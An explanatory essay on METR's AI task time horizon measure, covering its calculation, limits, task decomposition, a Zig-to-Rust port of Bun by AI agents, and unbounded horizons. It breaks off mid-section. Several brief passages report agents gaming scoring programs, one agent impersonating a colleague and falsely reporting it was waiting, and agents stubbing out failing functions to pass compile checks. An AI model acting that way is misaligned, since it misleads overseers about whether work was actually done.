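# What an AI Task Time Horizon Means At and Beyond Human-Level Competence

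## What a task time horizon is and how it is calculated

A task time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An AI agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through a task over many steps. An agent's X% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent is predicted to succeed X% of the time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. A time horizon given without a percentage is the 50% horizon.

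METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a public chart of estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses the time tasks take humans as a common unit for comparing models. Benchmark scores gave no good way to put a model from 2019 and one from 2025 on the same scale, because models were saturating each new test faster than the last and a percentage on one test has no clear relation to a percentage on another. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has an estimated horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, has one of about 110 minutes.

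The time a task takes humans also predicts failure well on these tasks, and its logarithm explained roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the results, suggests that this is because agents often seem to have the skill for each step but to struggle with stringing many steps together.

### From tasks to a fitted curve

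METR starts with a collection of tasks. The 2025 paper used 170: 97 software tasks from the HCAST set, which take from a minute to 30 hours; seven eight-hour machine-learning engineering problems from the RE-Bench set; and 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which the team wrote so that the scale could include models from before 2023. The tasks include picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data between two formats when only examples show the rules (56 minutes), and making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster (8 hours). In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14. A program scores every task, so both suites exclude work whose quality only a person could judge.

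Skilled contractors then attempt the tasks, and each timed attempt is called a human baseline. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running tracker of its estimates, the contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of the TH1.1 data, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that tasks typically had about four attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

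The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person finishes a task in 2 hours and another in 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The ordinary average is 5 hours, so a slow attempt raises the geometric mean less. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, later wrote in a note for METR that ordinary averages would have raised the figures by about 25%.

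METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa defends this on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He concedes that the task lengths would go up if METR treated a failure after X hours as evidence that the task needs more than X hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failures into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that the horizons rise by 28–47%. The doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double as new models come out, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Leaving out failures therefore affects the estimate for a single agent, such as a four-hour horizon, much more than it affects the trend.

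METR next runs each agent several times on every task, eight times in the 2025 paper and six times for the current tracker. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. Many tasks have a clear right answer, but where the score is continuous, METR sets a cutoff to represent human performance. In HCAST the cutoff is the target that the contractors also had to reach, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that far exceeds the cutoff gets the same credit as one that barely passes it. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program and correct those results.

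The last step turns these results into a success curve, the agent's success rate as a function of task length. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The values h and β describe the agent, and the regression chooses them to best match its record of successes and failures. Each task counts for less if it comes from a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls with length. With a large β, the agent succeeds at nearly every task shorter than h and almost none that are longer, while with a β close to zero, task length hardly matters.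 Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from 1 hour to 2 hours cuts the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from 8 hours to 16.

For an agent with β = 1 and h = 4 hours, the formula with natural logarithms reduces to p = h/(h + t).

| Task length (t) | 4/(4 + t) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4/4.25 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4/5 | 80% |
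| 4 hours | 4/8 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4/20 | 20% |
| 64 hours | 4/68 | 6% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is 4 hours divided by 99, or a little under two and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios in real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot change independently. Kwa points out that an agent that gets better at very long tasks may therefore end up with a flatter curve, which shortens its 80% horizon. He thinks a 99% horizon cannot be measured yet, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

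Even the 50% horizon is a rough estimate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa has written that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If each run were an independent draw at the fitted probability, all of an agent's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agree in 83%. Much of the apparent randomness in the curve therefore comes from differences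 between tasks that take people equally long.

The two statisticians also question the formula's assumption that a task's difficulty for an agent rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. When they estimated the shape from the data instead, the line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 would then be a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curves predicted results on tasks held out of the fit better than the straight line did, mostly for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They see no reason in advance to expect a straight line for tasks longer than the present ones.

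### What the horizon does not measure

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's view that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart because the measures behind it are complex. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, but it is easily misread as two hours of unattended work by an agent. METR leaves the agent's time out of the calculation. On tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another, that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

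The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor guide to how demanding a task is, because failure inflates it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague. It renamed its own chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes and accomplished nothing. According to the paper, repeated errors can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs can also consist of easy decisions, as in a simulated vending business where agents use more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The time a human needs for the task does not depend on how the agent performs, so it can serve as a measure of how demanding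 the task is.

The horizon is most misleading as a guide to how much of a job an agent can do. The contractors start each task without context, as a new hire would, while the employee who would normally do the work already knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a ten-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours.

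The kind of work matters as much. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software. Results also vary within a single occupation, as OpenAI's figures on its own research work show in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In October 2026 its agents finished 46% of assignments of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but 25% of those to write software for running models. OpenAI used its own assignments and time estimates, so the 46% does not translate directly into a METR horizon. It is still modest for a year in which METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Models also fell short on judgement. For METR's November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America,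 models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Doubling an AI's time horizon does not mean it can automate twice as much work. Kwa expects that an agent that needs help half as often will fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix, and some work is not worth delegating to an agent with a success rate below 98%.

### Ngo's scale and the one-month landmark

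Richard Ngo proposed grading AI by human time before METR published its chart. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) places artificial general intelligence, or AGI, on a continuous scale instead of treating it as a single threshold. It defines a t-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-second AGI has to beat them at trivia and recognising objects, a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short text and doing simple computer tasks, and a one-hour AGI at exams and most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-day AGI would negotiate business deals and run scientific experiments. A one-month AGI would found a startup, write an operating system and make new scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. The definition leaves out how many copies of the AI there are and how long the AI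 itself runs, and METR later left out running time too. Ngo's main intuition was that staying coherent for long periods is very difficult, for people as well, and that training a system on long tasks takes more computation and calendar time.

A reader commented under the post that tasks that take a person a month can differ greatly. He thought language models might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, but might never be able to do a month of original research on a new kind of laser sensor. Ngo answered that models would not master all one-month tasks at once, but would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect. METR's data partly support both views. Within software, human time predicts success well, but across domains horizons differ by orders of magnitude.

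METR's scale is narrower than Ngo's. It covers mostly software and research tasks, and it measures whether the agent reaches a fixed standard, while Ngo asked whether it beats an expert who has a deadline. Kwa and colleagues therefore warn that a one-month horizon is not the same as a one-month AGI. They still used one month as the landmark for their forecasts, and set it at 167 hours, counting only working time. They chose it partly because of Ngo's claim about what a one-month AGI could do, and partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value at around a month. An agent with a one-month horizon might so pick up the context of a workplace as a new colleague does, which METR's contractors lack. The paper's central estimate for reaching the landmark was mid-2029 on the trend since 2019, but on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 it could come in 2027 or earlier.

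That landmark is about ten times the 16 hours up to which METR trusts its TH1.1 estimates, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help with part of the problem, but another part comes from the definition. A task's length is the time taken by people who succeeded at it, or an expert's estimate of that time, and an agent has a 50% horizon only if its success rate falls to 50% at some length. Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. This leaves open what the number means when the agent is at least as good as the people who set the scale.

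## What counts as one long task, and how people split long projects

A one-month time horizon means something only if there are tasks that take a month, so it matters what counts as a single task. METR says on its tracker that a task has to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially divided into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems therefore counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts isn't one long task either, because many people or copies of an AI could each search part of the text. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can make sense of.

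METR's rule distinguishes the total work in a project from the work that has to happen in order. Let W be the total hours of work, and S the hours in the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. A team of n people needs at least W/n hours, and no team can finish in less than S. For the maths problems, W is 1,000 and S is 1, so 1,000 people could finish in an hour. If a system has 1,000 faults that each take an hour to repair, and each fault shows up only after the previous repair, then W and S are both 1,000 and extra people hardly help. The rule excludes work like the maths problems, where S is tiny compared with W.

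Anson Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that AI systems quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. He gives this as an example of a domain where their time horizon is much longer than on software. Under METR's rule, this does not count as a long task, despite the days of reading, because it is a short search done many times.

METR's choice of human time as a yardstick rests on a similar idea. David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, said in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that one intuition for what METR is trying to measure is the number of actions a task requires, though he called that hard to pin down. METR times people who already have the relevant skill, so that the result depends less on how rare the skill is. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, counts sequential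 decisions instead of hours. A thousand maths problems also take many actions, but few of those actions depend on one another.

### The decomposition argument

People finish projects that last for years without ever working for years at a stretch. They divide the work into days and weeks, hand parts of it to colleagues and keep notes. The decomposition argument applies this to AI. With L standing for some length of task, such as a day, it has four premises:

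1. Any long project splits into pieces no longer than L.
2. Splitting the project and joining the finished pieces are themselves tasks no longer than L.
3. Someone can write down what the later pieces depend on, and whoever does those pieces can read it within L.
4. There is a way to check each finished piece.

If all of this holds, a year-long project involves only the kinds of work found in day-long tasks. An agent that is reliable on every task up to length L can then do projects of any length by splitting them, doing the pieces one by one, checking them, leaving notes for itself and joining the results. "Reliable" has to mean much more than a 50% success rate at L, and even then errors might accumulate over thousands of pieces.

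Ho considers the case where L is only one second. An agent that could do every one-second task could in principle automate the whole economy, since every larger task splits into smaller ones. He calls this absurd, because splitting work so finely makes the pieces depend heavily on context and makes it hard to tell which piece was responsible when the whole succeeds or fails. Typing any one character of a program takes less than a second, but choosing the right character requires knowing what the program is for. Nearly everyone would agree that the premises fail at one second, but people disagree about whether they become true at some longer L, such as a day or a month, and for which projects.

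### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A software project from May 2026 comes close to a direct test. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in releasing memory, which Rust's compiler mostly rejects. The port took 11 days. AI agents running on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the code under Sumner's supervision, at a cost of around $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At METR's 167 working hours a month, that is about 6,000 hours of work.

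Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with at most four at a time and 16 agents in each. Each workflow looped through pieces of work. For each piece, one agent did the work, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then examined every field of every data structure to work out how long the program needs the memory behind it, and saved the answers in a table for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated the rest.

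| Stage | One piece of work | Check on the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the use of memory | One field of a data structure | Two reviewing agents |
| Translation | One of the 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents, who compared it with the original and the guides |
| Compiling | The errors in one module or file | The Rust compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Running Bun's commands | A crash in one command | A run of the command and two reviewing agents |
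| Passing the tests | One failing test file | Bun's existing tests and two reviewing agents |

Sumner's estimate of 6,000 hours averages about four hours of human work per file. This average is crude because the estimate also covers joining the files together, but it puts the typical piece well below 16 hours, the longest task length at which METR trusts its own estimates. So the project did split into short pieces, and written guides were enough to keep dozens of agents to the same conventions.

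Joining the pieces was the larger job. The agents had a complete draft less than two days after the first commit, but none of it worked. Sumner wanted about 100 separate modules, and Rust does not allow such modules to depend on each other in a circle. The Zig program had been a single unit, which allowed these circles, and no agent could remove them by working on one file. One workflow decided where the tangled code should go, and another moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Getting everything to compile, run and pass the tests, along with some tidying, took the remaining eight days. The port supports the premise that joining is a set of short tasks, at least for a program whose overall design already exists.

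Checking the port was unusually easy because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and ran unchanged on the new version. They contain more than a million assertions. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms. But he lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that both the reviewing agents and the tests had missed. In one case an agent had written 64 as a placeholder for a size that should have been 2,048, with a comment leaving the correct value to a later phase. Nobody filled it in, so the limit on the number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into it. The handover failed even though the agent had written down what the later work needed, which is all that the third premise requires.

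The port doesn't show whether an agent could have split and run the project alone, because Sumner supervised it throughout, by himself. He decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, partly because of his experience with an earlier port from the language Go to Zig. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and repaired the process when it went wrong. At first the agents ran commands that undid one another's work. Later, when he asked for every module to compile, agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs, and he had to change the instructions to the reviewers.

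Bun also came with a full specification, which engineers building something new do not have, because the old program already fixed what each piece had to do and how the pieces fitted together. The evidence for the port's scale is mostly Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. Independent evidence comes from Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a Bun version number newer than any public release. That supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic already ships the port, but not his claim that the port replaced a year of work.

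### Debugging, choosing a direction and learning a field

Debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault also splits into short pieces, since one session of forming a guess, changing the code and running the system may take an hour. But the sessions have to happen in order, and each depends on the record of earlier ones. Suppose L is eight hours and every session adds notes that take five minutes to read. After 96 sessions, reading the notes takes all eight hours. A summary of fixed length keeps the reading time from growing, and Chen and colleagues describe agents whose software uses such summaries on long tasks, at some risk to correctness. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details will matter for faults that have not yet appeared. An agent could instead keep all the notes and search them, but it has to know what to search for. Checking is uncertain too, because a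 repair that removes one fault may cause another that shows up ten sessions later.

The assumption that someone can check a finished piece of work holds less well for choosing a research direction. The choice may take an afternoon, but the only full check is to pursue the direction, which can take months, and a failure may be due to bad execution instead of a bad choice. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has produced gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November 2026 update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

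OpenAI's researchers similarly think they are still better than the models at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. The researchers were judging their own advantage over the models, and one of them doubted that it would last long.

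A defender of the decomposition argument can answer that people get no quick check on a research direction either. They choose, are often wrong, and start again. An agent that chooses as well as they do would be no worse off, and since the choice takes an afternoon, an agent that is reliable on every task up to a day long would by definition choose well. This is correct, but the argument assumes a lot by starting with such an agent, because agents are not equally reliable on all work of the same length. They do well at monitoring training runs, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts their success rate at 35% for launching them. iXBT gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. These tasks may differ in length as well as in kind, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But most long projects need several kinds of work,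 and the L in the argument has to be a length at which the agent is reliable on all of them.

The agent also has to recognise when a piece is finished. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have an external check. They also cite evidence that a substantial share of the successes reported on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems scored by tests, came from weak tests or from answers leaked into the training data. Bun's tests and compiler provided the kind of external check that many projects lack.

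Learning a new field over a year may be the hardest project to split. The year divides into lessons, and exams can check them, but a student mostly carries ability from one lesson to the next. A student who kept perfect notes but forgot everything else each night would have to relearn calculus before every physics class. METR's scale does not cover this kind of work, because its contractors already have about five years of relevant experience on average. Filan raised the point with Rein by comparing multiplying 67 by 34 with solving a simple differential equation. People who can solve the equation may need no more time than people doing the multiplication, and the measurement does not include the years they spent learning how.

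An AI model may not need those years either. Its training covers the textbooks, so in an established field it can start where the student finishes. But its training doesn't cover unpublished knowledge, such as the quirks of one laboratory's equipment or why a company abandoned an earlier design. Agents have to learn this on the job or from other people's notes.

### Whether any tasks are longer than L

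If the four premises are true, every project longer than L would split into pieces no longer than L, and METR's rule would count it as many short tasks. There would then be no tasks longer than L on which to test an agent, so the agent's success curve would have no data past L, and a 50% horizon of a month would describe tasks that do not exist. If the premises are false, there are long tasks to measure, but reliability at L no longer guarantees success on them. So someone who uses the decomposition argument to predict very long horizons cannot also expect METR's scale to record them.

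METR's rule excludes work that splits "trivially", meaning without effort, into independent pieces. The decomposition argument also covers projects that take skill to split and more skill to join. The Bun port needed guides before the translation and eight days of joining afterward, so it could reasonably count as one task. A horizon above L would then measure whether an agent can plan the pieces, brief whoever does them and combine the results, as well as do each piece.

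This makes the boundary depend on how easy it is to brief a worker. Dividing the port among 64 engineers would have meant bringing all of them up to speed on Bun, while 64 copies of Claude could start at once from a written guide. As agents get better at starting this way, work that is one long task for a team of people may become many short ones for AI. METR's rule covers both cases, since it depends on whether many people or many AI calls could share the work. Task length is still measured by how long humans take, but whether the work counts as one task may come to depend on the agents doing it.

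One argument that long tasks will remain is that the pieces of a project have to be integrated. A project with n pieces has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, which for Bun's 1,448 files is more than a million. Most pairs don't affect each other, and people can join the pieces in rounds, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, so 1,448 pieces need only 11 rounds. Each join stays short if a brief description of the two halves is enough to connect them. Engineers design software with this in mind, and companies divide into departments for the same reason. But some faults can't be found in any single piece. Bun's circular dependencies ran across files, and a program can be too slow even though every part is fast enough on its own.

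Tacit context is a second reason. The gap between METR's contractors and the maintainers of the same code shows how much not knowing a project holds a newcomer back. It doesn't show that this knowledge can't be written down, because nobody had tried to write it all down for the contractors. Ho's example is email. When he wrote, the best models could do software tasks of about an hour half the time, and most emails take less than an hour, yet billions of people still wrote their own. The emails he received included a follow-up to an earlier conversation and a request for feedback on someone's work. To answer them, an AI would need to know what people said in person, what Ho thinks of the work and what kinds of opportunity interest him.

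Each email is a short task, but writing it takes years of context from the job, which an agent given only the email lacks. Ho suggests that full automation might require regularly recording people's conversations, which would raise privacy problems. Much of the obstacle is therefore access to information, and an employer could remove some of it by giving agents access to the same records and meetings as its staff. Ho considers it an empirical question how much different tasks depend on context and whether longer ones depend on it more.

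The last reason is that some work may need a single mind from beginning to end. A person who spends a year on one difficult problem develops a sense of which approaches are dead ends and which are only unfinished, and can write down at most part of it. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" to mean that an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal. They list loss of coherence among the typical failures of agents on long tasks, along with forgetting decisions and declaring half-finished work complete.

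But the person with the year-long problem also stops every evening, so the work is already split into day-long pieces. People carry memory and skill from one day to the next, as well as notes. Chen and colleagues list the ways an AI system can keep information: in the text in front of the model, in an external store that it searches, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The decomposition argument as usually stated relies on notes, so it covers only the first two. An agent whose weights changed as it worked would be more like the person, and could do long serial projects even if nobody could write down everything the later pieces depend on.

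## The argument that a human-level agent has an unbounded horizon

The decomposition argument starts with an agent that is reliable on short tasks and tries to extend its reach to long tasks by splitting them into short ones. In an appendix to METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues give a more direct argument, which starts with an agent that already matches people. They write that if an artificial general intelligence can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, its X% time horizon must be infinite.

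METR's scale includes only tasks that people can do. If an agent succeeds at least X% of the time on each of these tasks, its success curve never drops below X%, so it has no finite X% horizon. This argument assumes that the agent succeeds on long tasks, so it does not need the four premises about splitting, joining, handing over and checking work. In his later note for METR, Kwa still calls the argument a good one.

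Kwa and colleagues point out that an infinite horizon only means being able to complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, not having unlimited ability. Such an agent may fail at every task that no person can do. It may be slower or more expensive than people, since the scale doesn't include the agent's own time. The horizon may also be unbounded at one success rate and short at another. An agent that succeeds on 60% of even the longest tasks has an unbounded 50% horizon, but its 99% horizon may be a few minutes.

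Even a trivial program can have an unbounded horizon on a narrow enough set of tasks. For example, the task might be to square a ten-digit number, keep the middle ten digits, and repeat this a million times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a team can't split the work. At five minutes a step, a person with a pencil would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 working years. A ten-line program gets the right answer every time within seconds, and it could handle longer chains too. METR would not rate this as a 40-year task, since its contractors have computers. But any horizon, bounded or not, describes an agent's ability on some set of tasks, and the paper's argument is about the widest possible set.

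### Which tasks people can do

If the premise covers every task that some expert can do, the agent has to match the best oncologists, tax lawyers and compiler engineers all at once, which no single person does. METR's tests require much less, and their tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench on 16 sources of messiness, such as novelty, a finite resource or the need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

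On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messier and cleaner tasks, but they remained lower on the messier tasks throughout. Long tasks also tend to be messier than short ones. An agent could therefore succeed more than 50% of the time at every length on clean, automatically scored software tasks while its horizon on messier work is still a few days. Its horizon would be unbounded on METR's scale, but the agent would not be the human-level agent that the argument describes.

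The argument assumes a success rate of X% on every task, but a horizon depends only on the average success rate at each task length. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks of every length and always fails on the other 40%. It has an unbounded 50% horizon, even though it can't do many tasks that people can. So matching people on every task is sufficient for an unbounded horizon, but not necessary.

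Very long tasks cause a different problem, because METR bases a task's length on the people who succeeded at it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, so by METR's rule the proof is a seven-year task with a single human baseline. But mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than three centuries, and almost all of them would have failed if given seven years. If an AI attempted an equally hard conjecture and failed, it would be odd to conclude that it can't do what people can do in seven years.

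The conclusion depends on what "can do" means. If it covers every task that anyone has ever completed, the agent in the argument has to solve problems like Fermat's at least X% of the time. With X at 50, that is far better than any mathematician. An agent only as good as the best people would drop below 50% at some task length, so its horizon would be finite. If "can do" covers only the tasks that experts complete more often than not, a human-level agent stays above 50% at every length where such tasks exist, but the longest of them may take far less than ten years. Kwa and colleagues report that their contractors often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks in METR's set, which take hours, though this was partly because of how METR paid them.

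People do finish ten-year projects, such as compiling a large dictionary, digging a tunnel or translating an author's complete works. These mostly follow a known method, and many people can work on them at once, so under METR's rule much of the work would count as shorter tasks. People fail at most of the ten-year problems that are hard to split, like proving a conjecture or working out a new theory. Biography may be an exception. A biographer who spends ten years on one life works alone, has to remember the early chapters when writing the late ones, and often finishes. But it would be hard to set a standard for such a book that a program, or even a panel of historians, could apply consistently.

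If tasks like this are rare, the safest version of the argument is that a human-level agent's success rate stays above 50% up to the longest tasks that people usually complete. This is weaker than claiming an infinite horizon, but it still implies that the success curve stops falling, which would be unusual.

### Three curves for a month-long task

Whether an agent's success curve stops falling depends on the longest tasks, where METR has the least data. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so an agent's success rate on a one-month task of 167 hours has to be extrapolated with a formula, and three formulas give very different answers.

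The simplest is a constant failure rate, in which the agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour's worth of task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), describes this as his earlier hypothesis about METR's agents. Success then halves with every additional h hours, where h is the 50% horizon:

p = 2^(−t/h)

With a 16-hour horizon, the chance of completing a 167-hour task is 2^(−10.4), or about 0.07%. METR's logistic formula with β = 1 and the same horizon gives 16/(16 + 167), or about 9%, which is more than a hundred times as high. The third curve levels off at 60%:

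p = 0.6 + 0.4 × 16/(16 + t)

The formula gives a 63% chance of success on the 167-hour task and never drops below 60%, so the agent's 50% horizon is unbounded. But its 80% horizon is 16 hours, because the formula gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 at t = 16.

| Task length | Constant failure rate, 16-hour horizon | Logistic, β = 1, 16-hour horizon | Levels off at 60% | Logistic, β = 0.8, 90-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
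| 1 hour | 96% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 hours | 27% | 35% | 74% | 71% |
| 167 hours (a month) | 0.07% | 9% | 63% | 38% |
| 2,004 hours (a year) | almost 0 | 0.8% | 60% | 8% |

The last column is a logistic curve that stays within about 3 percentage points of the levelling one up to 30 hours. TH1.1 has so few tasks of eight hours or more that chance alone moves a measured success rate by around 8 points. Measurements on METR's tasks therefore could not distinguish these two agents, although one has a 50% horizon of 90 hours and the other's horizon has no limit.

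METR's method would give something like 90 hours for both, because its logistic formula can't represent an unbounded horizon. The success rate h/(h + t) falls towards zero as t grows, and the same happens for any β above zero. If β is zero, the curve is flat, but then the agent does as badly on one-minute tasks as on one-year tasks. No choice of h and β gives an agent that is nearly perfect on short tasks and steady at 60% on long ones.

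Most other formulas share this limit. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. Some put a ceiling on the success rate for very easy tasks, but none of those with a fixed formula put a floor under the rate for very long ones. Four others are more flexible and could in principle level off. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. When METR added simulated errors to the task lengths, one of the flexible methods sometimes produced a curve that never fell to 50%. This reflects the small number of long tasks more than Opus 4.6's ability.

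In METR's fit, results on short tasks also affect the curve at long task lengths. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

The difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian estimated is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If it became flat again at, say, a month and stayed flat, longer tasks would be no harder for an agent than month-long ones, and its success rate would level off. The present data neither support this nor rule it out.

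### The evidence on a constant failure rate

Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8³ = 0.51 chance of completing all three. The exact ratio is log 0.8/log 0.5 = 0.32, and it is the same for every agent because the model has only one parameter. METR can check this prediction without any month-long tasks.

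The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are all well below a third. They range from 0.17 to 0.25 in the 2025 paper. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.1. Part of the shortfall from a third comes from errors in the task lengths, which shorten the estimated 80% horizon and can lengthen the 50% one. After METR corrected for these errors, four fits gave ratios between 0.17 and 0.20, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

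A lower ratio means that success falls faster than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of survival:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

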